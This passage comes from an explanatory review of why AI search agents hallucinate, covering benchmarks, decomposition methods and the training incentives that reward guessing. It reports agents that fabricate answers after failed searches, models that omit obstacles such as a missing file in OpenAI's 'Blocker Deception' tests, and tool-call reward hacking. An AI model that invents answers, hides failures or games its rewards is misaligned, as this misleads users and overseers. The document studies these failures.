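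The 57% is also a share of the errors that started chains, not of all errors. Actions based on earlier hallucinations were rare, at 0.2% to 1.8% of actions in the five systems with visible plans.

Zhan and colleagues also asked a language model to find the earliest uncorrected error behind each wrong short answer. For most systems, the model most often chose a claim that the agent had fabricated partway through its research. This fits the idea that a fabricated final answer often begins with a fabricated note. However, the model was told that the final answer was wrong, which may have made it more likely to find an error.

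Even when the checker found no earlier hallucinations in a run, the commercial agents often invented a final answer, whereas Salesforce's agent tended to decline to answer. A program that checked only the agent's notes would have missed these invented answers.

Agents may overlook evidence because of when they find it and how often it appears. In the trajectories, all six systems made more use of what they found early, even when later searches returned more relevant pages. They also favoured information that appeared in many passages. Among the most relevant groups of passages, the agents ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. On a multi-step question, the crucial fact may appear on only one page, so agents could miss it. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent barely changed these patterns, although Zhan and colleagues tried this on only 20 tasks.

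### Search reduces hallucination but does not remove it

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without web search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite sources for its claims. The benchmark uses long conversations rather than multi-step search puzzles, but the results show how much search helps.

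For the first three subjects, Fan and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if its source does not exist or does not support it. Their checking program opens cited sources, including PDFs, and searches for more evidence if needed. On about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. For programming, Fan and colleagues instead count a whole reply as a hallucination if it uses software packages or functions that do not exist.

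| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases, as did Claude on programming.

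Search was much better at preventing invented sources than invented details. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Claude's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason may be that the models often could not open the PDFs they found, so they cited real papers without having read the details. These citations are harder to catch than invented ones, because a reader who only checks that the paper exists will find nothing wrong.

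Fan and colleagues do not compare the claims with everything the model retrieved, so they can't separate fabrication from misattribution the way DeepHalluBench does.

A separate test used short questions about obscure things. The models were more likely to abstain when asked about an invented artwork or research paper than about a real but little-known one. This suggests that questions about invented things may be too easy as a test of abstention. A half-familiar name seems more likely to make a model guess.

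### Everyday use and the newest models

HalluHard and DeepHalluBench are deliberately difficult, so the most relevant figures for ordinary use come from companies that can sample their users' conversations. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering models from 2025 and earlier, shows much lower rates than either benchmark. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made incorrect claims 4.5% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. About 4.8% of GPT-5's responses contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

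These figures count only incorrect claims, so they miss unsupported claims that happen to be right, such as a correct guess from memory. Most everyday questions are also much easier than those in BrowseComp.

Even figures from the same company can be hard to compare. Aigazine reports that in a later OpenAI system card, a document describing a model's safety tests, 1.1% of claims from GPT-5's reasoning mode were incorrect, down three-quarters from the earlier figure, but 7.3% of its responses contained a major error, more than in the earlier chart. The model was nominally the same, so OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts or the marking. On the later test, GPT-5.2 did somewhat better, with 0.8% of claims incorrect and 5.8% of responses containing a major error.

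There are few published figures on unsupported answers from late-2026 models. The hallucination chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one test, which covers cases that users had flagged. Those cases are not a random sample, so the test can't show how often unsupported answers occur in everyday use. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

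*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's results, describes a test of whether its models admit uncertainty. On factual questions in several languages, Claude Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time and gave a wrong answer 12.1% of the time. That is encouraging, but the test measures what a model can recall, not what it would do after ten failed searches. In the experiment with missing Wikipedia passages, Claude Opus 5.5 did have a search tool, and it almost never declined to answer.

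Google's factuality benchmark includes web search. A Google model ranks first, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises some scepticism when a company designs the test that its own model wins. The article adds that Google keeps some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test.

OpenAI lists its most relevant tests for search agents under deception instead of hallucination. The GPT-6 Astra card includes one called "Broken Search Tool", and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports that in two tests its newest models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. The equivalent for a search agent would be failing to mention that its searches had failed. OpenAI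 found that extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

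## How do agents break a question into steps, and where does this go wrong?

In the *Hafnia alvei* example, Search-R1 searched for several unknowns at once, while ASearcher searched for them one at a time. Splitting a question into smaller, searchable ones is called decomposition. Researchers have tried prompting models to do this, writing programs to organise it, and training models to do it.

One question can illustrate all of these methods: "What is the castle in the city where the performer of the album *A Collection 1984–1989* was born?" Jane Siberry performed the album, she was born in Toronto, and the castle in Toronto is Casa Loma. As with the perfume question, each search depends on the result of the one before.

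Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues gave this question to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, without a search tool (*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, 2022). GPT-3 wrote that the album was by the British band The The, that The The was born in London, and that the castle in London is the Tower of London. The last step is reasonable on its own, but the first step named the wrong performer.

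### Models often fail to combine facts they know

One might expect a model that knows every fact in a chain to answer the whole question, but often it can't. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. For two-step questions, it is:

(questions where the model answers both parts correctly but not the whole) ÷ (questions where it answers both parts correctly)

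If a model can answer both parts of 80 questions but only 48 of the whole questions, the gap is 32 ÷ 80, or 40%.

Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models, but newer models also show the gap. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that a given park is in. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. Models trained to reason before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, though the two may differ in other ways. For DeepSeek's models, reasoning reduced the gap from 41% to 31%.

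Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, but they still make many mistakes. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test with questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the same as Tesla's age when he died?" Models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

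A common mistake is to stop one step early. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models could recall nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains but correctly answered only 11 or 12 of the full questions. Their typical wrong answer was the intermediate one, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. The same mistake on the castle question would give "Toronto". *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that a model may retrieve the intermediate fact correctly in its early layers but not use it in later ones.

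The gap may exaggerate the problem, because a model that answers a part correctly once may not do so reliably. *Composition Collapse* (2026) therefore describes a test that counts only facts a model gives consistently when the question is reworded. Some failures remain even on this test. Training on chains of a given length removes most of these failures at that length, but helps much less with slightly longer or shorter chains.

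None of these tests involves searching, but they are relevant to search agents because an agent that has found every fact still has to put the facts together. Writing out the steps helps with this and gives the agent something specific to search for.

### Prompting a model to work step by step

Press and colleagues designed a prompting method called self-ask to narrow the gap. The prompt contains worked examples in which the model writes a follow-up question, gets an answer, and writes the next one. For the castle question, the follow-up questions would be who performed the album, where Jane Siberry was born, and what the castle in Toronto is called. A program can send each one to a search engine and paste in the answer. "Where was Jane Siberry born?" is much easier to search for than the original question.

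ReAct (2022) is more flexible because the model's notes don't have to be questions. For example, the model might write that it needs to find the performer. It would then search Wikipedia for the album and receive the first five sentences of the page. If no such page exists, the model gets a list of similar titles and can write a note about which to try next.

Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from ReAct and 50 from the same model reasoning without search, and sorted them by cause:

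| Cause of the wrong answer | ReAct | Reasoning without search |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including getting stuck repeating a step | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | Not applicable |
| Answer was right but worded differently from the reference | 29% | 28% |

ReAct still hallucinated, despite the drop from 56% to 0%. As described earlier, some of its *correct* answers contained invented material. Some of its faulty reasoning may also count as hallucination, if the pages didn't support its conclusions.

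ReAct was no more accurate overall than reasoning without search, answering 27.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly against 29.4%. Search mostly changed the kind of mistake the model made. Writing out thoughts helped only a little, since a version that searched without writing thoughts scored 25.7%.

Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, searches after every sentence of reasoning. On the castle question, it works like this:

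1. The program searches for the whole question and collects several paragraphs.
2. The model reads them and writes one sentence: "A Collection 1984–1989 was performed by Jane Siberry."
3. The program uses that sentence as the next search query and adds the new paragraphs to the collection.
4. The model writes that Siberry was born in Toronto, and the program searches for that sentence in turn.
5. This continues until the model writes "answer is" or has taken eight steps. The model then reads the collected paragraphs and writes its reasoning and answer afresh.

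With GPT-3, IRCoT found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single search did. Khot and colleagues checked the model's reasoning by hand on 40 questions from each benchmark. Compared with a single search, IRCoT halved the number of questions where the reasoning contained a factual error on HotpotQA and cut it by 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. They counted any false statement as an error, whether or not the retrieved text supported it, so these figures don't quite measure hallucination.

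A weakness of IRCoT is that it uses the model's own sentence as the next search query. If the model wrongly wrote that the album was by The The, the search would return real pages about The The, and the agent would have good sources about the wrong band.

### Planners, workers and graphs

As an agent searches, its context window fills with pages, most of which it no longer needs. Some newer systems keep the plan separate from these pages.

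*Advancing Multi-Agent RAG Systems with Minimalist Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mujica, a system that divides the work between a planner and a worker, which are the same model with different instructions. On the castle question, the planner would ask the worker who performed the album. The worker would search, select the passages that answer the question, and send back "Jane Siberry". The planner would then ask where she was born. The planner sees only these short answers, so irrelevant text in the search results can't affect what it asks next.

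The planner can also send several questions at once if they don't depend on each other. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the task is to find out whether the directors of two films have the same nationality. The planner sends the questions about both directors together, then the questions about both nationalities. This doesn't help with the castle question, because each step needs the answer to the one before.

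The drawback is that the planner never sees the worker's sources. If the worker misread a page and reported that Siberry was born in London, the planner would have no source text to check the claim against.

In *G-ReAct*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe three problems that appear when an agent relies on a long, unorganised record of its search. The agent repeats searches, loses track of the question's conditions, and drifts away from what it was looking for. Their system, also called G-ReAct, starts by turning the question into a graph. For the castle question, the graph might have four nodes: the album, the performer, the city and the answer. The links would record that the performer made the album and was born in the city, and that the castle is in that city. Every node and link must quote words from the question, which stops the model from adding its own conditions.

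The agent then searches in rounds. After each round, the model extracts facts from the results, lists candidates for each unknown node, and notes which conditions each candidate meets. The program discards the rest of the text and starts the next round with the question, the graph and these notes.

This is a sensible way to keep track of every condition, but it could also preserve a mistake. The program never lowers a candidate's confidence rating, and if a later round leaves out a candidate rated "high", the program puts it back. So if The The got a high rating early on, it would stay on the list for the rest of the search. The instructions do tell the agent to treat candidates as hypotheses, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the graph is correct.

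### Learning to split questions through training

Agents such as Search-R1 get no instructions on how to split a question, but they can learn useful ways to do so during reinforcement learning if those ways lead to rewarded answers.

*S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on MuSiQue. With a search tool but no further training, the model matched the reference answer in 1.5% of attempts. Training with Search-R1's method raised this to 25.4%, and the paper's own method raised it to 34.5%.

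Part of their change was to the reward. Search-R1's outcome reward gives an agent nothing if it runs two good searches and then fails on the last step. Goel and colleagues instead used the average of two scores:

reward = ½ × (1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0) + ½ × (share of the needed documents that the agent retrieved)

Suppose the castle question needs three documents. An agent that found two of them and gave a wrong answer would get ½ × 0 + ½ × 2/3, or about 0.33. An agent that found all three and answered "Casa Loma" would get 1. But an agent that found none of them and guessed "Casa Loma" would get 0.5, which is still more than the agent that found two documents and answered wrongly.

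*Erase to Improve* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent by scoring each step. The agent gains credit for searches that find new evidence and for correct intermediate answers, and loses credit for retrieving the same documents again. On MuSiQue, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the reference answer 23.6% of the time, compared with 10.6% for one trained only on final answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 24.4% and 19.6%.

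It is hard to tell how much of either improvement came from better splitting, because both systems changed in other ways. Goel and colleagues also made training more stable and added harder questions, and An and colleagues' system also erases faulty steps and retries them (a later section covers self-correction).

### Does planning beat searching freely?

A few experiments compare more and less structured searching with the same model. They use different scoring rules, so the rows of this table are not comparable with each other:

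| Comparison | Benchmark | More planning | Less planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question before any search, or deciding after each search (Goel and colleagues) | MuSiQue | 19.9% | 45.2% |
| | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 32.9% | 65.1% |
| | HotpotQA | 43.0% | 58.7% |
| Separate planner and worker, or one agent doing both (Wu and colleagues) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, as a database of facts | 57.6% | 54.9% |
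| | 2WikiMultiHopQA, as text | 23.4% | 23.2% |
| Training on graph-guided searches, or on ordinary ReAct ones (Yang and colleagues) | BrowseComp | 28.5% | 21.0% |
| | BrowseComp, Chinese version | 45.3% | 31.8% |
| | xbench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 73.0% |

Goel and colleagues give the clearest evidence that planning can do harm. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro eight attempts at each question and counted the question as correct if any attempt was right. On MuSiQue, the agent answered fewer than half as many questions correctly when it split them into steps in advance as when it searched freely. The likely reason is that a plan written before the first search can't include names the agent has yet to find. The plan can include "where was the performer born?", but a useful search has to name the performer, Jane Siberry. The agent also found more of the needed documents when it searched freely, about 82%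 against 63%.

The one exception was four-step questions from CofCA, a benchmark with altered facts, where splitting the question in advance scored slightly higher, at 61.8% against 58.9%.

Mujica avoids this problem because it can update its plan after each round. When Wu and colleagues tested a small model with no extra training, separating the planner from the worker made little difference on ordinary text. Letting the planner ask independent questions together helped more, adding 1.6 percentage points on text and 3.9 on the database.

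Yang and colleagues trained both agents from the same model on the same 618 questions, so the difference in results should come mainly from the graph-guided searches. The gains were large on both versions of BrowseComp. On xbench-DeepSearch, the graph-guided agent did slightly worse on its first attempt but slightly better on average accuracy (67.7% against 66.0%), so there was probably little real difference.

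G-ReAct also helped models that had no special training. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, it raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39.1% to 43.9% and OpenAI's o3 from 54.3% to 56.9%, with slightly fewer tool calls.

The running notes, which record what the agent has already found, seem to help about as much as the graph, which plans what it should look for. On the Chinese version of BrowseComp, Yang and colleagues' score fell from 52.3% to 48.4% when they removed only the graph, and to 46.9% when they removed only the notes. On xbench-DeepSearch, removing the graph lowered the score more than removing the notes did.

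These experiments all measured correct answers, not hallucination. A plan could help an agent find more answers without making it less likely to make up the ones it can't find.

### Five ways that splitting fails

Decomposition can fail in at least five ways, which have different effects on the answer. These examples use the castle question, and all except The The are hypothetical:

| Error | What the agent does | What it answers |
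|---|---|---|
| No split | Searches for the whole question and gets general pages about castles | A castle it remembers, with no support |
| Dropped condition | Forgets the word "born" and looks for a castle in a city where Siberry recorded an album | A real castle, with a good source, in the wrong city |
| Wrong intermediate entity | Decides that the performer is The The | The Tower of London, with support for every step except the one that named the performer |
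| Drifting query | Reads about Siberry's other albums and tours, and never returns to her birthplace | A guess at the city, followed by a castle that is really there |
| Sub-answers combined wrongly | Finds all three facts but stops one step early | "Toronto", which is her birthplace but not a castle |

A simple fact-checker can miss a dropped condition or a badly combined answer, because every sentence may match a source. The agent has given a supported answer to a different question. It hallucinates only if it states or implies that this answer fits the user's question.

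Few researchers count these errors separately, so the available figures are rough.

An agent can go wrong by not splitting a question into steps, since one search is often not enough, as with the perfume question. Khot and colleagues give the example of asking which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The roller coaster's page doesn't give the country, so an agent that stops there can only guess or abstain.

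**Dropped conditions.** Agents can easily lose track of conditions when a question has many of them, as BrowseComp's do. An agent may find a person who fits four of five clues and accept that person as the answer. The closest figures on this problem are DeepHalluBench's rates of neglected sub-questions, which varied widely between agents.

Actions based on earlier hallucinations were rare in DeepHalluBench, but one wrong intermediate entity, such as the wrong singer, is enough to misdirect every later search. The answer can still be right by accident, because if the wrong singer also came from Toronto, the agent would answer "Casa Loma" anyway.

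**Drifting queries.** The nearest figures count all failed searches, not only those caused by drifting queries. ReAct's searches returned nothing useful in 23% of its wrong answers. In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash write multi-step questions and another try to answer them. When the second copy never reached the expected answer, the cause was a failure to retrieve the evidence in 54% of cases, another error by the searching agent in 20%, and a faulty or ambiguous question in 26%. A search may fail because of the search engine rather than the query, so drift accounts for only some of the 54%.

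Models can answer each step correctly but combine the answers wrongly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models answered both sub-questions correctly but got the whole question wrong in up to 18% of cases. In the *Hafnia alvei* example, Search-o1 made this kind of mistake after finding all the right documents.

### How errors add up

Even a reliable agent can struggle with a long chain. Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, that every step depends on the one before, and that the agent never fixes a mistake. The chance that *n* steps all succeed is 0.9 multiplied by itself *n* times:

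- For four steps, 0.9⁴ = 0.656, or about 66%.
- For eight steps, 0.9⁸ = 0.430, or about 43%.

So an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any single step would still fail most eight-step questions. Xu and colleagues' results make it possible to compare this calculation with real agents. They tested models on questions designed to need between three and seven searches:

| Searches intended | Calculation at 90% per step | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-3B, trained on similar questions |
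|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72.9% | 80.0% | 42.3% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 67.0% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 57.3% | 25.3% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 48.7% | 25.0% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 37.3% | 23.3% |

Gemini's accuracy falls faster than the calculation predicts. Each step may be harder in a longer question, and Xu and colleagues allowed only ten turns, which leaves little room for failed searches when a question needs seven searches. By contrast, the small model's accuracy is nearly the same on questions that need four searches and questions that need seven.

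One reason is that a question may need fewer searches than its writer intended. In Xu and colleagues' tests of their question-writing method, only about half of the usable questions needed as many searches as planned. First drafts were often too easy. In 35% of these cases, this was because several of the facts were in the same document, and in 21%, because a single query found several documents at once. The castle question might also need fewer searches than planned, because a biography of Siberry could give both her albums and her birthplace.

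The calculation also ignores the fact that agents sometimes repair their mistakes. An agent that had settled on The The might open the band's discography, notice that the album isn't there, and search again. Xu and colleagues had Gemini label the kinds of reasoning in 200 correct trajectories, 100 from MuSiQue and 100 from their own questions. Gemini identified self-correction in 31% of the MuSiQue trajectories and 55% of the others. Since the sample included only successful attempts, we can't tell from these figures what share of all mistakes the agent caught.

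Fixing even some mistakes makes a big difference over a long chain of steps. If an agent noticed and fixed half of its mistakes, its success rate per step would rise from 90% to 95%. It would then complete an eight-step chain 66% of the time, about as often as an agent that fixes none of its mistakes completes a four-step one.

The calculation gives the chance that a chain breaks, not the chance that the agent fabricates an answer, because an agent with a broken chain can still abstain.

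## Why does an agent answer when it has not found the evidence?

Agents often state an answer even when their searches have failed. One likely reason is that their training does not reward them for admitting that they did not find the answer.

### A wrong guess costs nothing

Suppose an agent has searched for the singer's birthplace in the perfume question and found only perfume shops. Under Search-R1's outcome reward, a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. If the agent's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected rewards are:

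- Guessing: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*
- Abstaining: 0

Any guess with some chance of being right therefore beats abstaining, even if the chance is one in a thousand.

Many search agents learn from these rewards through a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which compares each attempt at a question with the agent's other attempts at it. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, give the calculation for Search-R1:

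advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the agent attempts the perfume question eight times, and its searches fail every time. It guesses "McComb" once, names other towns six times, and once reports that it did not find the answer. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.3307. The advantages are:

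| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One lucky guess ("McComb") | 1 | (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.3307 = +2.65 |
| Six fabricated wrong answers (such as "Houston") | 0 | (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.3307 = −0.38 |
| One honest abstention | 0 | (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.3307 = −0.38 |

An agent that admits it has not found the evidence gets the same score as one that makes up a wrong answer. In Search-R1, everything the agent writes in an attempt shares a single advantage, so rewarding a lucky guess also reinforces the useless searches and any invented reasoning that came before it.

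A correct guess is reinforced most when correct guesses are rare. If four of the eight guesses had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only +1. If none had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the agent would have learned nothing from the question. The agent therefore learns to guess from questions where guesses sometimes work. It may also guess on questions where guesses never work, but we can't tell from the formula alone whether it will.

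Two newer training methods, BAPO and AWA-RL, change the reward so that abstaining can pay off (a later section covers them).

### Benchmarks also reward guessing

The same argument applies to tests that count only correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess in exams because a blank answer scores nothing. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. An abstention always scores 0, but at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0.

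Kalai and colleagues point out that even when a model can search, grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer.

The main concern in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" is that developers choose and adjust models to do well on popular benchmarks. Of the ten benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. Scoring affects search agents more directly, because the same right-or-wrong score is often used as the training reward.

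Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model's guesses are often wrong. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Hard search questions often ask about obscure facts, so an agent's memory is likely to be least reliable on questions where its searches are most likely to fail.

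By "hallucination", Kalai and colleagues mean a plausible falsehood. Unlike the support-based definition, this leaves out lucky guesses.

The team tested part of the argument in a later version of the paper. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. They scored the results by accuracy, and then again with one point off for each wrong answer:

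| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the consistency check | Score with a penalty | Score with a penalty and the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its score when errors were penalized. A developer who looked only at accuracy would probably reject the check.

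Kalai and colleagues propose stating the marking scheme in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), then the expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a penalty of 3, for instance, *t* is 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

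When the researchers added such instructions, the models abstained more as the stakes rose. This is evidence from an intervention, because the researchers changed the stated rules. But the models didn't abstain enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

The experiment changed the models' instructions, not their training, so it can't show that accuracy-based training caused the guessing. It also used short factual questions instead of multi-step searches.

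### Does a model know when it is guessing?

A student in an exam usually knows when an answer is a guess, but a language model may lack that information. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the incentive argument assumes a model has access to its own uncertainty. It argues that better incentives might reduce guessing but could not give a model a way to distinguish true from false.

This objection weakens the proposed remedy more than the diagnosis. When answers are marked only for accuracy, guessing scores better on average than not answering, whether or not the model can detect that it is guessing. But a penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can distinguish guesses that are likely to be right from those that are not.

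Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's internal activity contains some information about whether its answer is right, but much less of this information seems to reach the reader. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, such as "I think" or "probably". Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But given one right answer and one wrong one, a reader who used hedging to tell them apart would succeed only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models were not prompted to hedge, so they may have had more information about their uncertainty than they wrote down.

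If a model can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it has to withhold many right answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this loss unavoidable, and argues that many claimed reductions in hallucination come from models declining to answer more often. In Kalai and colleagues' results, for example, the consistency check reduced Grok 4's errors but also lowered its accuracy by 13 percentage points.

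The effect of incentives is also hard to separate from that of a simple lack of knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues (2025) name both as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows little in both cases, but the honest response differs.

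According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short summary of the 2025 paper, some questions have no findable answer, however well a model searches. Better search tools alone would therefore not eliminate guessing.

### What agents learn from questions with missing evidence

Zhao and colleagues found many training questions that an agent could answer correctly but could not have answered from the evidence the benchmarks listed.

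The agent was Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA. It attempted each question eight times, with up to four turns per attempt, and searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many research projects use. The prompt told it to base its answer strictly on what it retrieved and not to make up information. But the reward depended on the answer, not on whether the agent had followed these instructions.

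The benchmarks list the documents that support each answer. When Zhao and colleagues looked for these documents in the 2018 copy, they found that supporting evidence was missing for 3,321 of the 9,000 questions. If the agent had answered only from that evidence, it would have failed all eight attempts at each of these questions and learned nothing from them. Instead, it answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once:

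| Result of the eight attempts | Questions | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 831 | None, because the rewards are all the same |
| Some correct | 866 | Strengthens the correct attempts and weakens the others |
| None correct | 1,624 | None, because the rewards are all the same |

Only the 866 questions with mixed results matter here, and they make up nearly 10% of the training set. On these questions, training may have rewarded the agent for remembering or guessing the answer instead of finding the evidence.

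Luck can't explain most of the 831 questions that the agent always got right. Even on a question with only two plausible answers, such as which of two films came out first, an agent that guessed at random would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right eight times in a row. The agent more likely remembered these answers or found them on pages that the benchmark doesn't list, so some of them may have had support.

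To test whether the missing evidence mattered, Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents and trained the agent again. They also trained it without the 3,321 affected questions. They did this with Search-R1's method and with three others (GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO) that assign credit to individual steps. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks, with the repaired collection available to every agent during the test:

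| Training method | Original collection, all questions | Affected questions removed | Repaired collection, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7% | 45.8–46.1% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 44.1% | 45.8–46.0% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 43.7% | 46.8–47.9% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 44.0–44.9% | 44.6% |

(The middle column gives a range because they trained on both collections.)

Repairing the collection raised scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. When the questions with missing evidence were removed, the original and repaired collections gave results within about a point of each other, so those questions caused the gap. Training on them also seems to have harmed the agent, since with every method it did better after training on the remaining 5,679 questions than after training on all 9,000 with evidence missing.

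This is good evidence that training on questions with missing evidence makes a search agent less accurate, but weaker evidence that it teaches the agent to guess. Zhao and colleagues inferred the guessing from the pattern of correct answers, and did not measure how often the trained agents gave unsupported answers. If training had rewarded memory over search, we might expect the agents to search less, and three of the four did. The agent trained with IGPO, for example, averaged 1.7 searches per question instead of 3.0. But the Search-R1 agent searched more, averaging 2.2 instead of 1.7.

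Crediting individual steps did not avoid the problem, since the three other methods each had mixed results on between 698 and 890 questions. Rewards for searching can also lead to "tool-call hacking", which a later section covers.

Even with complete evidence, an agent can learn to give better answers without learning to write better queries. Zhao and colleagues had the untrained model write its own query at each step of their trained agents' trajectories, using the same search history. The Search-R1 agent's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model's. Queries from two of the other agents also did slightly worse than the untrained model's, but the GiGPO agent's queries did much better, finding 49.6% against 40.0%.

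### Falling back on memory and holding on to early findings

The outcome reward can't be the only cause, because models invented answers before anyone trained them to search. GPT-3 had not been trained to search when it attributed Jane Siberry's album to The The. It had learned in pretraining to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a question is usually an answer.

Search agents can use the same ability to answer from memory when a search fails. Chandradevan and colleagues showed this by withholding the evidence and finding that the agents still answered. But their experiments can't show whether the agents relied on memory because of their rewards, their pretraining or both.

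Agents may also keep relying on what they find early. In the *Hafnia alvei* example, Search-o1 kept its first conclusion after finding better evidence. The six agents in DeepHalluBench also used pages they found early more than later ones, even when the later ones were more relevant.

This evidence comes only from reading trajectories, and it has other possible explanations. An agent usually looks first for the fact that everything else depends on, such as the name of the singer, so it has good reason to keep using its early pages. A proper test would show the agent the same pages in a different order. Anchoring may also explain why an agent keeps a wrong conclusion, but not why it reached that conclusion without evidence.

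### Training a model to reason can make it invent more

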